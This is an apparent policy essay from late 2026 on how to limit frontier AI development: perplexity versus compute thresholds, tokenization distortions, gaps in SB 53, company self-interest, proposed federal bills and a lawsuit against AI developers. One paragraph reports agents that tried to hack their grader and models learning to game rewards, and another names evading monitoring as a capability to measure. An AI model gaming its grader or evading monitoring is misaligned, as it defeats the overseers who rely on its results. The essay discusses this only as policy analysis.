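On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), using his own company's loss curve. He called the article a valuable contribution and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he did not think loss would work by itself as a limit, for three reasons.

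Perplexity doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, which has been a great deal. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives his figures for each model's loss and its score on AECI, an index of overall capability on which higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity, approximate | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
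| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no visible difference in loss. An industry limit of 0.89 at the time would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's own models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

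Kaplan's second objection was that developers can change the score by changing how they organise training or format the test. For example, a company close to a limit might leave some material out of pretraining and teach it to the model afterwards, which would make the score look safer but leave the finished model much the same.

A company can also look better or worse unintentionally. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. The stronger model in the example gave the whole line a probability of 1/16, which over four tokens is a log-perplexity of 0.69. If another company's model gave the same line the same probability but divided it into five tokens, its log-perplexity would be 0.55, although it had predicted the line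 equally well. Under a shared limit of 0.6, only the second company would have to stop. Testers can fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, provided everyone uses the same text. At present each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' curves fall but not how low they are.

The third objection was that if a limit stopped developers from improving their pretraining but left reinforcement learning unrestricted, they would do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thought this could be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards may learn to earn them in ways its developer didn't want, and the agents in Amodei's account of the July incident had tried to hack their grader.

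Kaplan proposed using several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each is closer to what people fear than a score for predicting code, but they are harder to define, and a developer that disliked one result could dispute how the tester had weighed it against the others. Days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

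Each company's position was partly self-interested. A carelessly designed per-token limit would make Anthropic's models appear closer to the limit than OpenAI's, so Anthropic had a reason to oppose one even though Kaplan's objections all seem right. OpenAI had improved its models from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely through the later stages of training, as Mowshowitz noted, and perplexity would have counted hardly any of that progress. A legislator would have needed help from someone who knew about tokens to discover either fact, because neither was evident from the proposals' general aims.

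### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan's reply also revealed a problem for existing law that sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer operations than that to train, and that public estimates of their computing had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification from the company that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so a narrow way of counting does not explain why the models fell below the threshold.

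SB 53 and the RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, so they would not cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵. The European Union's lower threshold would still cover it.

Anthropic may still be covered by SB 53, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer under the law. Kaplan wrote "most", and a reader of backslashN's post thought his statement was consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded it. But some duties apply only to particular models, such as the report a company must post before it makes a new frontier model available. The law would not require that report for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable the model was.

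Growing efficiency makes the problem worse every year. If developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 could be matched with 10²⁶ in 2025 and about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Neither state adopted the falling threshold that Markus Anderljung and his co-authors had suggested in 2023.

backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion about treaties. Several plans for international agreements depend on inspectors watching the largest computing centres, on the assumption that nobody could build a dangerous model anywhere else. If frontier models need less computing than people believed, inspectors would have to watch many more buildings, and some of the relevant ones may already be outside any plan.

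Governments learned about the gap because Anthropic mentioned it while arguing with a competitor, not because a regulator discovered it. Without that disclosure, an official relying on outside estimates would have gone on believing that the law covered models it did not. Anthropic deserves some credit, since a company that wanted to stay under the threshold unnoticed would have said nothing, but the disclosure was voluntary. The most obvious replacements for the threshold are now perplexity, which OpenAI favours, and the set of measures Anthropic favours, and the companies hold nearly all the data needed to choose between them.

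### Who should set the pace

Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, objected that the companies were asking to write their own rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar complaint about Amodei. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make the dangers worse and that regulation could change what companies do, and he was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he questioned whether anyone should let the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow down, was preparing to go public and had just had two profitable quarters in a row.

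The design of a limit affects who gains from it. If a leading company scores 150 on some index and a rival scores 140, a rule that lets each improve by ten points a year will keep the leader ten points ahead. A rule that forbids anyone to go above 155 until safeguards improve will let the rival catch up. The speed limits in Amodei's later proposals resemble the first rule, and Pachocki's common limits resemble the second. If Karpf was right that Anthropic was ahead, each design suits the company that suggested it. That may well be a coincidence, because Amodei mainly wanted speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but legislators should still know which company each design favors before they choose.

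Amodei said that a coordinated plan would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage. He also wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law can restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products. If the companies need an exemption before they can agree on limits, governments have some leverage to ask for something in return, such as access to the unredacted evidence or the right to appoint the evaluators.

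### Alexander's defence of the warnings

Other critics made the older and simpler charge that the warnings were a trick. The blogger Scott Alexander replied on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He addressed the charges of advertising, distraction and regulatory capture together, and gave three reasons why he thought they were all clearly false.

His first point was that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. By his account, more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get more priority. That implies a median of at least 10 percent, compared with 5 percent in the survey that Emma Hoes and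 Fabrizio Gilardi mention, though the two surveys may have worded the question differently. He also named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and former company researchers such as Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to promise not to criticise it.

The survey is good evidence that the fear extends well beyond the companies' employees. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are as worried as insiders, because it doesn't compare the two groups, and people who are uneasy about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its future. Hinton is also not a pure outsider, since he worked at Google until 2023. But the alarm plainly does not come mainly from companies, as the critics' theory requires.

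The second reason was that the leaders who give these warnings began giving them before they had companies to promote. Alexander found a recorded debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence, before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei told a podcast that he feared a race in which safety would suffer and hoped that the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body modelled on NATO.

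Alexander's remaining argument was that such a plot would be incredibly stupid. Opponents of the companies have since begun to quote the warnings in court, which supports his argument.

This is a convincing reply to people who think the fear is fake, but it does not answer Stoller, whose point holds even if every executive is sincere. Someone who honestly fears losing control of AI will still tend to pick a measure he already uses, a limit his company can accept and an evaluator he trusts. Alexander's own evidence can be read this way. The plan Hedley presented in 2017 and the one Amodei published in 2026 both begin with the laboratories agreeing among themselves and bring in international institutions later. Amodei has apparently held the sincere belief for nine years that companies should go first, and Stoller objects to that belief.

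A better reply to Stoller than Alexander's is that the companies published data along with their proposals, and outsiders quickly used it. Davidmanheim found the token problem within hours, and METR measured the acceleration within two days. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve four days after Mowshowitz publicly called on the company to do so. In 2023, independent advisers could suggest questions about GPT-4 but not answer them. By late 2026, some of them could find a flaw in a company's proposed limit faster than the other company did. But they could do this only with the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said he had no inside knowledge, suspected that METR's unredacted report already contained Anthropic's loss figures a month before the public saw them.

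### Proposals that would move the decision to governments

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned Amodei's plan into an outline for legislation. The outline included risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still thought a pause was infeasible and undesirable. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence that advocated similar steps across the industry. Altman said the laboratories had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices. If the companies draft those standards themselves, the accord will give presidential backing to the arrangement Stoller complained about.

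Members of Congress had put forward three larger proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model, according to Transformer's December 2026 comparison of the bills. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would change |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
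| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do to third parties, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is close to the licensing that Altman asked the Senate for in May 2023. OpenAI then spent much of the next three years asking for less regulation than that, so its response to the bill will help show whether it now supports licensing.

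The SAFE AI Act draft would do the most to change who defines the risk. It adopts Amodei's idea of placing evaluators inside the company, but has the government supply them. METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions to get access, whereas evaluators backed by statute could keep the full evidence and pass it to the regulator. They might not understand what they saw, however, because the government would have to hire from the same small pool of specialists as the companies and METR.

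Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR calculated, log-perplexity would fall by about 0.23 in that time, more than the gap between GPT-4o and the range that worries Pachocki. The models might therefore arrive before the evaluators who were meant to examine them. A government that wanted to act sooner could make the companies' voluntary commitments binding, though it would be starting from terms the companies set.

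International efforts have so far not addressed those terms. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Companies had used almost the same qualification at Seoul in 2024. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

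On 12 November in San Francisco, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal, an insurance publication, reports that the suit cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Unlike in the lawsuits Josh Hawley recommended to the Senate in 2023, the plaintiffs want a judge to act before the harm occurs.

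A judge is poorly placed to choose a threshold or a test, and would probably have to hear experts from both sides, many of them current or former company employees. But the defendants would have to explain under oath what they meant when they said their products might end humanity, which no senator has managed to make them do. The suit could also make the companies quieter, because lawyers will advise a chief executive to stop giving public warnings if those warnings become evidence against his company. Governments would then depend even more on people like Coxon, who can speak only by leaving their jobs.
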